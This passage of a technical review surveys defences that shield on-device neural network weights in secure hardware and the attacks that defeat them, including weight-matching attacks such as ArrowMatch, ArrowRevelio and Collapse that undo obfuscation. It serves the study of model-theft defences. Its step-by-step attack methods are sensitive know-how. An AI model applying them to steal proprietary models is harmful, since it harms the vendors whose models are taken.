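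For ResNet34 on UTKFace, hiding the largest weights was enough against model theft with only 5.22% of the computation in secure hardware. This was the lowest sufficient share, and it comes from the eight additional cases with ResNet34 and VGG19. ResNet34 needed 94.96% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on STL10.

The 5.22% threshold appears to correspond to Magnitude's recommended setting, 1% of the weights, where the attack on this model had already failed for unknown reasons, so it is probably not a separate finding. If that failure came from an unlucky training run for the attacker, the low threshold is also due to chance.

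The share of computation that must be shielded also depends on what the vendor wants to prevent. For this same model, preventing transferable adversarial inputs required shielding 74.82%. For AlexNet on STL10, a vendor hiding the last layers had to shield all the computation to prevent them, compared with 39.44% to limit the copy's accuracy. In both cases, a vendor who tested only the copy's accuracy would have shielded far too little.

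### Membership inference

Hiding the last layers works much better for DarkneTZ's original purpose, which was to prevent membership inference. Shielding an average of 16.51% of the computation reduced the attacker to guessing. The share that had to be shielded was also far more consistent, at 15.78% for AlexNet and 23.97% for ResNet18 on every task. DarkneTZ hid less than this in the main experiment, only a single layer, and the attacker was still right 64% of the time.

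The difference between the two attacks makes sense if the last layers hold most of the information a network has memorized about individual training records. Haddadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, found this pattern in a small VGG network trained on three image collections. A thief who wants a working classifier can train a new last layer on other pictures, but this doesn't restore the memorized information needed to find traces of a particular picture.

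One exception was ResNet34 on CIFAR-100, which needed 55.49% of its computation shielded. A second measure, the gap between the copy's accuracy on the victim's training pictures and on new ones, did not disappear until the vendor shielded about 76% of the computation on average. A gap of a few points is of little use to an attacker, but it suggests that the exposed layers still contain some information about the training records.

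### Choosing tensors by what the public model lacks

Each of the four selections in the sweep follows a simple rule of thumb. Li and colleagues find that designers commonly work this way, shielding a part of the network because they observe that it matters more for a certain attack. But shielding an important part may do little good if the attacker can download something close to it.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, build this point into their selection. (This Sun is not the one who led ShadowNet.) They choose individual *tensors*, which here means single tables of weights, such as the filters of one convolution. Each tensor $k$ gets the score

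$$I_k = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i^k}\, \Delta w_i^k \right) \times \Bigl( 1 - \cos\bigl( f(\text{victim}_k),\, f(\text{public}_k) \bigr) \Bigr).$$

The first bracket measures how much the tensor contributed to training. $L$ is the training loss, $\Delta w_i^k$ is the latest change to one of the tensor's $n$ weights, and the product approximates how much that change altered the loss. The product is negative when the loss falls, so the ranking presumably uses its absolute value. Dividing by $n$ gives the average per weight, so tensors don't rank highly just because they are large.

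The second bracket compares the victim with its public ancestor. The function $f$ is Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that most influence a network's decision. If the two models' heat maps have the same pattern at a tensor, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero. Suppose one tensor has a training importance of 10 and a cosine of 0.9, and another has an importance of 4 and a cosine of 0.2. Their scores are 1 and 3.2, so the vendor hides the second one first.

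The black-box attacker also has the public model, so hiding something that model already provides can't lower the attacker's result much. But a heat map only roughly indicates what the attacker can obtain, because it shows which parts of an image affect a network's output and little about what that output is. Heat maps for two models could both highlight a dog's head even if only the vendor's model can identify the breed.

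The score only ranks the tensors. To decide how many to hide, Sun and colleagues run the standard attack on the vendor's model. They look for a selection that keeps the copy's accuracy within one percentage point of its accuracy under full shielding.

A full simulation of the attack takes about 100 passes over the victim's answers. Sun and colleagues noticed that early training predicts the final result. If the copy's loss starts at about the same level and falls at about the same rate as it does with everything shielded, the selection of layers will probably pass the full test. Using this early prediction shortens the simulation to 10.9 passes on average.

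### The rerun and TensorShield's own results

Sun and colleagues also reran the attack on DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude and ShadowNet. They kept ResNet18 and VGG16, added ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, and replaced the face dataset with Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The earlier defences again failed to match full shielding. Hiding the final layer was often enough to protect small networks against membership inference, but not larger ones.

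A different team ran the second study and extended the original finding to new networks. It isn't a fully independent check, because both teams used the Knockoff Nets code and the same training settings. The copies' accuracies also aren't directly comparable between the studies, because the victim models differed in quality. The ResNet18 victim scored 60.72% on CIFAR-100 in the rerun and 79.94% in the original study.

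With TensorShield, the attacker's stealing accuracy was on average 1.03 times what it was with full shielding, and membership inference did no better than guessing. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, TensorShield shielded about 8% of the weights. Shielding the last four layers of the same network covered more than 85% of the weights but did not stop the attack.

TensorShield's scoring method accounts for much of the saving. Sun and colleagues compared it with ElasticTrainer, an earlier method that measures only a tensor's importance in training. TensorShield reached the same level of protection while shielding 70% fewer weights on average. In the ResNet18 example, it dropped five tensors that ElasticTrainer had selected. Three added little to what the public model already did, and the other two were very large for what they contributed.

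TensorShield was also faster than systems that protect every layer. On a phone development board, ResNet18 took 0.124 seconds to classify a CIFAR-100 image with TensorShield and 0.299 seconds with Occlumency, which runs the whole model in secure hardware.

### How far the two studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues say that nobody can predict the right amount of shielding without testing each model, and that so much testing would take prohibitive resources. Sun and colleagues agree that the right amount varies, but they propose testing each model with a method that needs fewer resources.

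The main dispute is whether a small, safe selection of layers exists. The sweep doesn't rule one out, because it included only four kinds of selection. If a vendor can shield or expose each of ResNet18's 21 layers separately, there are $2^{21}$ (about two million) possible selections. The sweep covered a few dozen at most, and nearly all of them followed a fixed order.

The headline percentages also measure different things, since Zhang and colleagues count computation and Sun and colleagues count weights. In ResNet18, the first group of blocks holds about 1.3% of the weights but does about a quarter of the computation, because it applies its filters at many more positions in the image. A selection with 8% of the weights could therefore account for much more than 8% of the computation.

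### Would a different attacker get through?

Sun and colleagues use the same kind of attack to choose which tensors to shield and to test the result. The test shows that the selection works as designed, but it is weaker evidence of protection against other kinds of attack.

Chance can make the problem worse. Suppose a selection leaves the attacker five points above the baseline, but has a one-in-ten chance of seeming to pass because the attacker's training run went badly. If a vendor tries ten such selections independently, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A fresh run of the attack would catch many of these false passes, but it isn't clear whether the published accuracies come from fresh runs. Even a fresh run would test the selection only against the same attack method.

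Sun and colleagues assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The values that pass between the secure hardware and the rest of the device are an obvious target for such an attacker. TensorShield masks these values only where they would help membership inference. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, it ran the critical tensors in secure hardware and masked none of the passing values.

Li and colleagues had warned about this kind of arrangement, because an attacker who can read both the input and the output of a shielded convolution can recover its weights by solving linear equations. A 3-by-3 filter that reads the outputs of 64 earlier filters has 576 weights, and applying it at 32 by 32 positions gives 1,024 equations per picture. Many of these will overlap, and a ReLU step inside the secure hardware would hide some outputs, so the attacker may need several pictures, but probably far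 fewer than the 500 allowed. If several consecutive layers are shielded, the attacker can't see the values between them but can still use the first layer's inputs and the last layer's outputs as extra training data. Sun and colleagues report no such attack on their own system.

TensorShield doesn't always keep the selected tensors inside the secure hardware. When the GPU is faster, it disguises them and runs them there, as it did for ResNet18 on STL10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The protection then depends on the disguise. Sun and colleagues describe undoing ShadowNet's disguise using the public model, but they don't describe trying to undo their own. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* lists later attacks, such as ArrowMatch, that match disguised weights to public ones.

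They also don't measure transferability, which may be the most important missing test for a face-recognition product. The sweep showed that a selection of layers can pass on accuracy and fail badly on transferability, and TensorShield leaves about 92% of the ResNet18 victim's weights readable.

No other team seems to have published an attack on TensorShield, although its code is public. Later work on selective protection hasn't settled the question. *PrivDNN* (2026) encrypts selected neurons and tests an attacker who resets the missing weights and retrains on a few labelled examples. This attacker can also freeze the readable weights and train only the missing ones, which would be sensible to try on TensorShield. But resetting the missing weights gives the attacker a weaker start than filling them in from a public pretrained ancestor.

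*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies selective shielding to large models that a vendor has fine-tuned with adapters, which are small sets of added weights trained on private data. Other systems shield all the adapters, which causes a lot of slow traffic between the secure hardware and the rest of the device, so AegisGuard shields only some of them and makes those smaller. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker's copy reached about 39% accuracy, the same as with full shielding, while the model responded two to three times faster than with earlier designs. Ziqi Zhang, one of the designers, led the study that found no dependable setting for the earlier defences. Unlike those defences, AegisGuard relies on the vendor preparing the model for protection during fine-tuning, so its results don't show that shielding a small selection would protect a model whose training is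 already finished.

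## Can disguising the exposed weights stop the attacker from using public ones?

Disguising the exposed weights could help a vendor more than choosing better layers to hide, because almost the whole network can then run on the GPU, provided that nobody can recover the real weights. Researchers have recovered them from most of the low-overhead disguises published up to 2025, using the public model as a reference. The victim's weights stay close to those of the public model it was built from, so an attacker can look for the arrangement of the disguised weights that most resembles the public ones. A scheme from September 2026 has not been broken so far, but its designers tested it only against the attack they built it to resist.

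### ShadowNet's repeated masks

ShadowNet adds a large random mask to each filter and then shuffles the filters. Zhang and colleagues could remove the masks without the public model because ShadowNet uses each mask on several filters. In the recommended setting, a layer with 100 filters has only 20 masks. ShadowNet also places the masks among the exposed filters, so the GPU computes their contribution and the secure hardware only has to subtract it.

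Suppose two filters have the weights $(0.02, -0.01)$ and $(0.01, 0.03)$ and share the mask $(5, -7)$. The attacker sees three filters in an unknown order:

$$(5.02, -7.01), \qquad (5.01, -6.97), \qquad (5, -7).$$

Subtracting the third from the first gives $(0.02, -0.01)$, the vendor's real filter. The attacker doesn't know which filters share a mask, but can subtract every filter from every other one and keep the small results, because filters with different masks have a large difference. A layer with 64 filters has 77 exposed ones, counting the masks, so there are fewer than 3,000 pairs to try.

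The attacker now has the real filters in the wrong order and can put more than 95% of them back in place by matching each one to its nearest public filter.

This account of ShadowNet omits the secret factor $\lambda_i$ that multiplies each filter in the original design. With that factor, distance would be a poor way to match a filter to the public one it came from. Multiplying a filter by ten moves it far from that public filter, and multiplying it by a tenth may leave it closer to an unrelated small filter.

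### ArrowMatch

*Game of Arrows* (USENIX Security 2025), by Wang, Dong and colleagues, solved this problem by comparing directions instead of distances. Ziqi Zhang, who led the original attack study, also worked on the paper. Its attack, ArrowMatch, treats each column of a weight table as an arrow. Shuffling changes an arrow's place in the table and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction.

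The usual measure of how closely two arrows agree in direction is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

It is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Suppose a public vector is $(3, 4)$ and fine-tuning has changed it to $(3.1, 3.9)$. Their cosine is

$$\frac{3 \times 3.1 + 4 \times 3.9}{5 \times 4.982} \approx 0.9996 .$$

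If the secure hardware multiplies the victim's vector by 0.1, the attacker sees $(0.31, 0.39)$. The public model also contains an unrelated vector, $(1, 0)$:

| Public vector | Distance from the exposed vector | Cosine with the exposed vector |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the true ancestor | 4.50 | 0.9996 |
| (1, 0), unrelated | 0.79 | 0.62 |

An attacker who matches by distance picks the wrong public vector here, but matching by cosine finds the right one at any positive scale. The attacker then rescales the exposed vector to the length of the public vector it was trained from, which gives about $(3.11, 3.91)$. The length is slightly off, but the direction is exactly the victim's, including all the changes from private training. Training on a few of the victim's answers then corrects the lengths.

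Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and unrelated vectors of that size are nearly at right angles, which makes the match much clearer. Wang and colleagues measured this on three fine-tuned models. The average cosine between a victim's vector and its true ancestor was 0.9994, compared with 0.20 for the next-best public vector and 0.005 for a random one.

Fine-tuning had turned those vectors by only about 2% of their length, far less than the 28% to 42% change in the image networks in the transfer-learning experiments. But the match doesn't depend on the change being this small, because a random change of 30% would still leave a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.96$.

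Wang and colleagues tested the attack on BERT-Base and GPT2-Base with four text tasks, on the image model ViT-Base with three image collections, and on the larger GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, with one text task. The attacker had labels for less than 1% of the training set. Averaged over these twelve cases, a black-box copy was 55.5% accurate and a copy of the unshielded model 90.1%. The five disguises fell between them:

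| Defence | How it disguises the exposed weights | Copy trained from the disguised weights as they are | Copy after ArrowMatch | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | scales them, and hides 20% of the weights | 35.7% | 88.3% | 95% |
| TSQP | trains them to differ from the public model, then scales them | 35.8% | 87.4% | 92% |
| TransLinkGuard | shuffles them | 39.5% | 89.1% | 97% |
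| Tempo | shuffles and scales them | 35.5% | 89.0% | 97% |
| ShadowNet | masks, shuffles and scales them | 38.1% | 88.9% | 97% |

For example, when TransLinkGuard protected ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, the attacker's copy had an accuracy of 5.37% with the shuffled weights used as they were and 89.89% after ArrowMatch, compared with 92.76% for the unshielded model.

The third column helps explain why these defences looked safe. Earlier papers often tested a disguise by training a copy from the disguised weights. These copies did little better than guessing, and worse than an attacker would do by ignoring the exposed weights and starting from the public model. The tests showed that shuffled weights are a bad starting point for training, but they didn't check whether an attacker could unshuffle them.

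As in the earlier studies, some of the black-box scores look too low, such as BERT-Base's 55.28% at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A better baseline would reduce the share recovered, but the ArrowMatch copies would still be within three points of the unshielded model on average.

ArrowMatch placed at least 99.98% of the vectors correctly in the cases Wang and colleagues list. It worked just as well when the vendor had fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular method that trains small added tables of weights instead of the whole model.

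TSQP is the most interesting of the five because it is designed to remove the similarity that the attack relies on. During training, it rewards the model for becoming less like the public model it started from. Wang and colleagues found that this reward has to stay small, or the model loses accuracy. TSQP helped most with GPT2-Base on MNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. There, the attacker's copy was 73.29% accurate, compared with 81.15% for the unshielded model. On most other tasks, TSQP made little difference.

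### ArrowCloak adds a shared mask

Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence of their own, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. For each layer it makes up one secret mask vector $v$, a random combination of the layer's own columns. It then adds a different multiple of $v$ to each scaled column and shuffles the results:

$$\hat{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v .$$

The secure hardware keeps $v$, the numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$, and the order. For an input $x$, it needs to compute $x \cdot v$ only once. It can then subtract the right multiple of $x \cdot v$ from each GPU output, divide by $p_i$ and put the outputs back in order.

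Extending the example's vectors to three numbers shows how this affects ArrowMatch. The public vector is now $(3, 4, 1)$ and the victim's is $(3.1, 3.9, 1.1)$, and their cosine is 0.9994. If the mask points along the third axis and adds 50 there, the attacker sees $(3.1, 3.9, 51.1)$. The cosine with the public vector falls to 0.29, so the true ancestor no longer stands out.

Against ArrowCloak, the ArrowMatch copies were 60.0% accurate on average, 4.5 points above the black-box baseline. The gap was much larger in two of the twelve cases, at 17 points for ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 and 18 points for BERT-Base on film reviews. On a computer with Intel SGX, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds with the whole model in secure hardware.

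### The claimed link to a hard problem

Defeating ArrowMatch doesn't show that a better attack would fail. To argue that it would, Wang and colleagues linked ArrowCloak to *Learning with Errors*, a mathematical problem behind several modern encryption schemes. Someone publishes a table of random numbers $A$ and the results

$$B = A S + E \pmod q,$$

where $S$ is secret, $E$ consists of small random errors, and mod $q$ means keeping only the remainder after division by $q$. Without the errors, anyone could find $S$ by solving linear equations. With them, nobody knows an efficient method.

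ArrowCloak's weights satisfy a similar-looking equation. Let $M$ be the secret table that undoes the disguise, so that $W_{\text{victim}} = W_{\text{exposed}} M$. Then

$$W_{\text{public}} = W_{\text{exposed}}\, M + (W_{\text{public}} - W_{\text{victim}}) .$$

The public weights correspond to $B$, the exposed weights to $A$, and the negated fine-tuning difference to the errors. Wang and colleagues checked that these errors roughly follow a bell curve and are large enough.

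*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, from August 2026, finds several faults in this argument, the most basic being that it tries to prove the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as Learning with Errors, Wang and colleagues would have to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. They only rewrote ArrowCloak to look like Learning with Errors, which doesn't show that it is hard to break, because many easy problems can be written in the form of a hard one.

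The details don't fit either. The argument turns the weights into whole numbers by multiplying every table by the same large factor, $\Delta$, and rounding. The product of two tables then contains $\Delta^2$, while the other terms contain only $\Delta$, so the equation no longer holds. Learning with Errors also requires $A$ to be random and independent of the errors, but in ArrowCloak both $A$ and the errors depend on the victim's weights.

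The test of the errors was also weak evidence. The fine-tuning differences met the size condition in every layer examined, but this is unsurprising because the vendor chooses the factor that multiplies them before the condition is applied. The differences followed a bell curve in all 73 layers of a BERT model but in only one of 48 layers of a ViT model. Although the BERT model met both conditions in every layer, the new attack still recovered it almost perfectly.

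*MOSAIC*, a separate preprint by Chiang and colleagues from 31 July 2026, had pointed out a flaw in the hardness argument but had not tested whether an attacker could recover the weights.

### How the shared mask gives itself away

ArrowRevelio, the attack in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, exploits the fact that ArrowCloak keeps its overhead low by using one mask direction for all the columns in a layer. An attacker can't separate the mask from the weights in a single column. But comparing columns exposes the mask direction, because the columns mostly point in unrelated directions and the mask stretches all of them along the same line.

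Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. In the tested models, the mask's squared magnitude was more than 1,600 times that of everything else in the layer, and the estimated direction was never off by more than 0.032 degrees.

The attacker then ignores that direction in both the exposed and the public vectors. In the example, dropping the third number leaves $(3.1, 3.9)$ and $(3, 4)$, whose cosine is 0.9996, as before. The rest resembles ArrowMatch, except that the attacker finds the best overall matching, using each public vector exactly once.

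A weaker mask would be harder to detect but would also hide less. If the mask has the same length as the vector and is perpendicular to it, the masked vector's cosine with the ancestor is still about 0.71, well above the 0.20 that Wang and colleagues measured for the next-best public vector.

The next table compares the two attacks on ArrowCloak. They come from different studies with separately trained victims, whose accuracies differ by less than half a point:

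| Model and task | Victim in the later study | ArrowMatch copy | ArrowRevelio copy | ArrowRevelio copy agrees with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 55.23% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | 91.63% | 73.51% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 90.83% | 52.87% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

ArrowRevelio used none of the victim's answers and took about 11.5 seconds on the BERT model. It also worked on a ViT model that outlines structures in medical images. On two image generators, it matched the vectors correctly, but the copies produced pictures that differed from the victim's in details such as accessories and backgrounds.

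The claim that the attack needs no answers from the victim may not hold for the last layer, because a new classification layer has no public pretrained version to match. For ViT and GPT-2, the 48 disguised tables appear to be the four in each of the twelve blocks, which would leave out the classification layer. If the vendor kept that layer in secure hardware, the attacker would have to relearn it from the victim's answers, as in the attack on DarkneTZ.

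### Masks in many directions

An obvious repair is to spread the mask over more directions. A mask of *rank* $r$ uses $r$ shared directions instead of one, and each column gets its own combination of them. LoRO, a defence published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, relies on such a mask alone. In the notation of *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, it exposes

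$$\hat{W} = W + A B^{\top},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow secret tables with $r$ columns each. The secure hardware changes the mask from time to time.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* includes a test of ArrowCloak with higher ranks. The model was BERT-Base on film reviews, whose masks lie in a space of 768 dimensions. The cost is the arithmetic that the secure hardware needs to remove the mask, as a share of what it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself:

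| Masked directions | Cost in secure hardware | Vectors matched correctly | Copy agrees with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.05% |

The attacker can still work out the order at every rank, but the copy gets worse. The small example shows why. ArrowRevelio looks for the scale $p$ and the amount of mask $b$ that best explain the exposed vector:

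$$(3.1, 3.9, 51.1) \approx p\,(3, 4, 1) + b\,(0, 0, 1) .$$

The best fit is $p = 0.996$ and $b = 50.104$. Subtracting the mask and dividing by $p$ gives about $(3.11, 3.92, 1.00)$. The first two numbers are close to the victim's. The third is exactly the public model's 1 rather than the victim's 1.1, because the attacker can't tell the extra 0.1 from the mask. In general, this fit gives the public model's value in every masked direction.

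The copy is therefore another form of the initial substitute, but it combines directions instead of layers. It has the victim's values in the directions the mask doesn't cover and public values in the rest. The attack on Serdab left open how well such a mixture works before any training, and this copy gives a rough answer. With a sixth of the directions filled from the public model, it gave the victim's answer for 90% of the reviews. With two thirds filled, it did no better than chance. These results come from only one model and one task, and small errors in the estimated scales may also have hurt the copies.

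The agreement figures also understate the danger because they describe copies that had no further training. An attacker allowed a few hundred answers from the victim model could use them to improve a copy that already agrees with it 74% of the time.

### Why not hide everything?

A vendor could add a separate random number to every weight. This *dense* mask has no repeated vectors or shared directions, so the exposed table would reveal almost nothing about the weights if the random numbers were large enough. But the GPU then computes $x(W + R)$, and the secure hardware has to subtract $xR$ to remove the mask. It can't compute $xR$ before it has the user's input. And because $R$ is as large as $W$, computing $xR$ takes as much work as computing $xW$, which the vendor wanted the GPU to do.

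For a table of 768 by 768 weights, the secure hardware would need the following number of multiplications or divisions for each input vector:

| Disguise | Operations in secure hardware | What an attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 0 | every vector's length and direction |
| Scaling | 768 | every vector's direction |
| Mask in one shared direction | 1,536 | everything outside that direction |
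| Mask on 1% of the weights | about 5,900 | the other 99% of the weights |
| Dense random mask | 589,824 | almost nothing |

The hardware would need the same 589,824 multiplications without any offloading. Each disguise that takes little compute does so because it has some simple structure, and the attacks use that structure.

GroupCover, a 2024 defence with higher overhead, sorts the columns into groups and mixes them by matrix multiplication, so an exposed column no longer corresponds to a single public one. The secure hardware's workload falls by only a constant factor, which depends on the number of groups. Wang and colleagues list GroupCover as protecting directions, but they left it out of their tests because of the overhead.

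### Four operations and one attack

*Understanding the Security Boundary*, which presents the September 2026 attack Collapse, shows that combining computationally light disguises helps less than one might hope. It reduces seven published schemes to four operations: a sparse mask $S$ on a few weights, a low-rank mask $L$, a scaling $D$ and a shuffle $\Pi$.

| Scheme | Operations |
|---|---|
| NNSplitter, Magnitude | sparse mask |
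| LoRO | low-rank mask |
| TransLinkGuard | shuffle |
| SOTER, TSQP | scaling |
| ArrowCloak | low-rank mask, scaling and shuffle |

A vendor can apply these operations in any order and as often as the cost allows, but the result always has the form

$$\hat{W} = (W + S + L)\, D\, \Pi .$$

Two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, and two scalings to one scaling. Shuffling before scaling is the same as scaling with reordered factors and then shuffling. Adding two low-rank masks gives another low-rank mask, though its rank may be higher. Any combination of these disguises therefore reduces to one scaling, one shuffle and one low-rank mask, so a single attack on that form covers every combination.

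Collapse exploits one of the defenders' precautions. LoRO, SOTER and ArrowCloak regularly replace their secret numbers so that an attacker can't learn them over time. The underlying weights stay the same, so each replacement gives the attacker a differently disguised copy of them. The attack uses four of these copies.

The attacker first works out which columns correspond in two views, without using the public model, by counting independent directions. Suppose the masks have rank 2, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each view. If both groups come from the same 32 original columns, together they span 36 directions, 32 for the columns and two for each view's mask. If five of the columns in the second group come from elsewhere, the total rises to 41. The attacker can therefore swap columns in and out until the count reaches its minimum, then pair up the columns one by one.

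The next stage finds and subtracts the low-rank masks. This overcomes the main limit of ArrowRevelio, which must use public values in the masked directions. Each new mask covers different directions, so the attacker can recover the directions hidden in one view from another. The calculation assumes $6r$ independent directions for a mask of rank $r$, which limits the rank to 128 in BERT's 768 dimensions. At that rank, removing the mask already takes a quarter of the full computation. The published procedure doesn't cover higher ranks, where the vendor saves less and less by offloading.

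In the last stage, the attacker compares the weights with those of the public model. Comparing directions gives the original order of the columns, as in ArrowMatch, and comparing sizes gives a first estimate of the scales. After that, the weights that still differ most from their public counterparts are probably the ones under the sparse mask. A short round of training on the victim's answers corrects the remaining errors.

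The Collapse paper tests its attack on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two newer language models, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. It counts an attack as successful if the copy's accuracy is at most five points below the victim's. It reports that Collapse extracts high-fidelity copies of models protected by the earlier defences, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO.

### The extended scheme

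The same researchers then added two operations that Collapse can't handle. One mixes each column with a few others, so that no exposed column has a single public counterpart. The other transforms the rows as well as the columns. This scrambles the positions within each vector, so comparing an exposed vector with a public one number by number no longer makes sense. With these additions, the copies Collapse produced were on average no more accurate than the black-box reference.

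The designers do not claim that the scheme is secure in general. They tested it only against the existing Collapse procedure and did not adapt the attack to the new operations. ArrowCloak was in a similar position in 2025, when it had reduced ArrowMatch nearly to the black-box level and nobody had yet published an attack designed for ArrowCloak.

An adapted attack might look for small groups of public columns that combine to closely match an exposed one, since each exposed column mixes only a few. The scrambled rows would make this much harder, and perhaps computationally infeasible. But the secure hardware has to undo the mixing and the scrambling with little computation, so neither can be arbitrary. An attacker would start by looking for the structure that makes them easy to undo.

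## What happens when only public weights are left exposed?

All the defences discussed so far expose some weights that the vendor trained on private data, in plain or disguised form. TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues proposed after attacking those defences, exposes only an unchanged public model and keeps everything trained on private data inside the secure hardware. It is therefore a good test of their diagnosis that the older defences fail because the vendor trains the network before partitioning it. If they are right, the attack should do no better against TEESlice than against a fully shielded model. It does a little better, but falls far short of producing a usable copy.

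### The design

The vendor starts from a public network, the *backbone*, and never changes its weights. Private training changes only the *slices*, small added layers that take the output of one backbone layer and pass a correction to a nearby one. A slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds. The vendor begins with many slices, then repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains, aiming to stay within 1% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model. On the device, the GPU computes the backbone's linear layers, the secure hardware computes the slices and the non-linear steps, and random masks hide the values that pass between the two.

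### The attack against TEESlice

Zhang and colleagues used ResNet18 as the backbone throughout and ran the same attack with the same query budget. They assumed the attacker knows the backbone and where the slices are. The attacker can copy the backbone exactly, but no public model contains anything like the slices.

Over the twelve main combinations of network and task, stealing accuracy averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline, compared with at least 3.76 times for the older defences. The attacker recovered about 8% of the gap between the two baselines, compared with 82% to 91% under the older defences. In the eight additional cases with ResNet34 and VGG19, stealing accuracy averaged 1.45 times the black-box baseline, and the attacker recovered about 11% of the gap.

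Unlike in the older defences, the weights TEESlice exposes had never been in contact with private data, so the attack's failure supports the diagnosis. The failure isn't explained by TEESlice hiding more of the model. Li and colleagues report that it kept an average of 3.44% of the computation in the secure hardware over all 20 cases, while the older defences usually needed most of the model there to reach the black-box level. The masks don't explain the failure either, because this attack uses only exposed weights and labels and ignores the values in transit.

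This result was also rather predictable, because a black-box attacker has already downloaded the exposed backbone and gains almost nothing by reading it on the device. It was less clear whether a vendor could build an accurate model under this restriction.

Adversarial inputs made on the copies fooled the TEESlice models 12% of the time on average, slightly less than the 15% for black-box copies. But Zhang and colleagues crafted these inputs on the finished copies, whose backbones had probably changed during training. The victim runs the public backbone unchanged, so an attacker could also look for inputs that disrupt it directly, which Zhang and colleagues don't report trying.

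For membership inference, Zhang and colleagues report an attacker success rate of exactly 50.00% in all 20 cases. A measured rate would normally vary a little, as some of the black-box figures do (from 49.91% to 50.08%). The exact figure may come from a classifier that gives every picture the same answer, or it may be an assumption, since they argue that a copy that wasn't trained on the victim's training data can't treat it differently from other data. Either way, the figure is little evidence about attacks that work from the victim's labels alone, which TEESlice isn't meant to stop.

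### Language models

On the three text tasks with BART, copies of the TEESlice models averaged 55.49% accuracy, compared with 56.05% for copies made by the black-box attack and 81.46% for copies made with no shield. The similarity to the black-box result is weak evidence of protection, because the black-box attack learned almost nothing on these tasks. On film reviews, both copies scored 50.92%, which is also the score for calling every review positive, if Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's standard evaluation set of 872 sentences.

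Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to larger language models with LoRA, which suits the design because it already keeps the public weights fixed. For an input $x$, a layer computes

$$W_{\text{public}}\,x + B(Ax),$$

and the vendor trains only the narrow tables $A$ and $B$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and tables eight numbers wide, the public part has about 16.8 million weights and the private part 65,536, or 256 times fewer. The secure hardware can therefore hold all the private weights. Li and colleagues report that this protects the model as well as shielding all of it.

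### Cases where the attack beats the black-box baseline

The average ratio hides some large differences. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the attacker's copy of the TEESlice model scored 30.87%, while the black-box copy scored 14.62%. If TEESlice exposes nothing private, the two attackers should do about equally well.

One possible reason is that they train different networks. The black-box attacker copies a VGG16 with a VGG16. The attacker on TEESlice trains a ResNet18 with slices, which may simply learn more from a few hundred answers. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows only the backbone and one who knows the architecture that the vendor would have used without TEESlice. The averages in this table are calculated from their individual results:

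| Defence and attacker's copy | VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Average, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 | Average, ResNet34 and VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEESlice, copy has backbone and slices | 30.87% | 29.1% | 29.8% |
| TEESlice, copy has backbone only | 25.65% | 31.2% | 31.8% |
| TEESlice, copy has the original architecture | 20.69% | 26.6% | 33.4% |
| Full shielding, copy has the original architecture | 14.62% | 24.3% | 23.0% |

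For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the choice of network accounts for about ten of the 16 points. The remaining six are within the variation between apparently identical attacks in these experiments. Knowing where the slices are doesn't seem to help, since copies without slices did slightly better on average.

This explanation doesn't work for ResNet34 and VGG19. With the original architecture in both settings, the attacker still scored about ten points higher against TEESlice than against full shielding. The largest difference was for ResNet34 on STL10, where the copy scored 42.02% against TEESlice and 20.77% against full shielding. A model built on an unchanged public backbone may be easier to imitate for an attacker who also starts from public weights, but poorly trained black-box copies could produce the same pattern. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations, and even the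 42% copy would make a poor product.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two defences with query budgets from 50 to 30,000 and found no significant difference in stealing accuracy. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. The *p*-value was 0.81, so an imbalance at least this large would occur about 81% of the time if the defences were equally good.

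That doesn't prove the defences are equivalent, because a test can miss a real difference when the results are noisy. To show that they are practically equivalent, Zhang and colleagues would have had to set a tolerable difference in advance, such as three points, and show that the true difference was very likely smaller.

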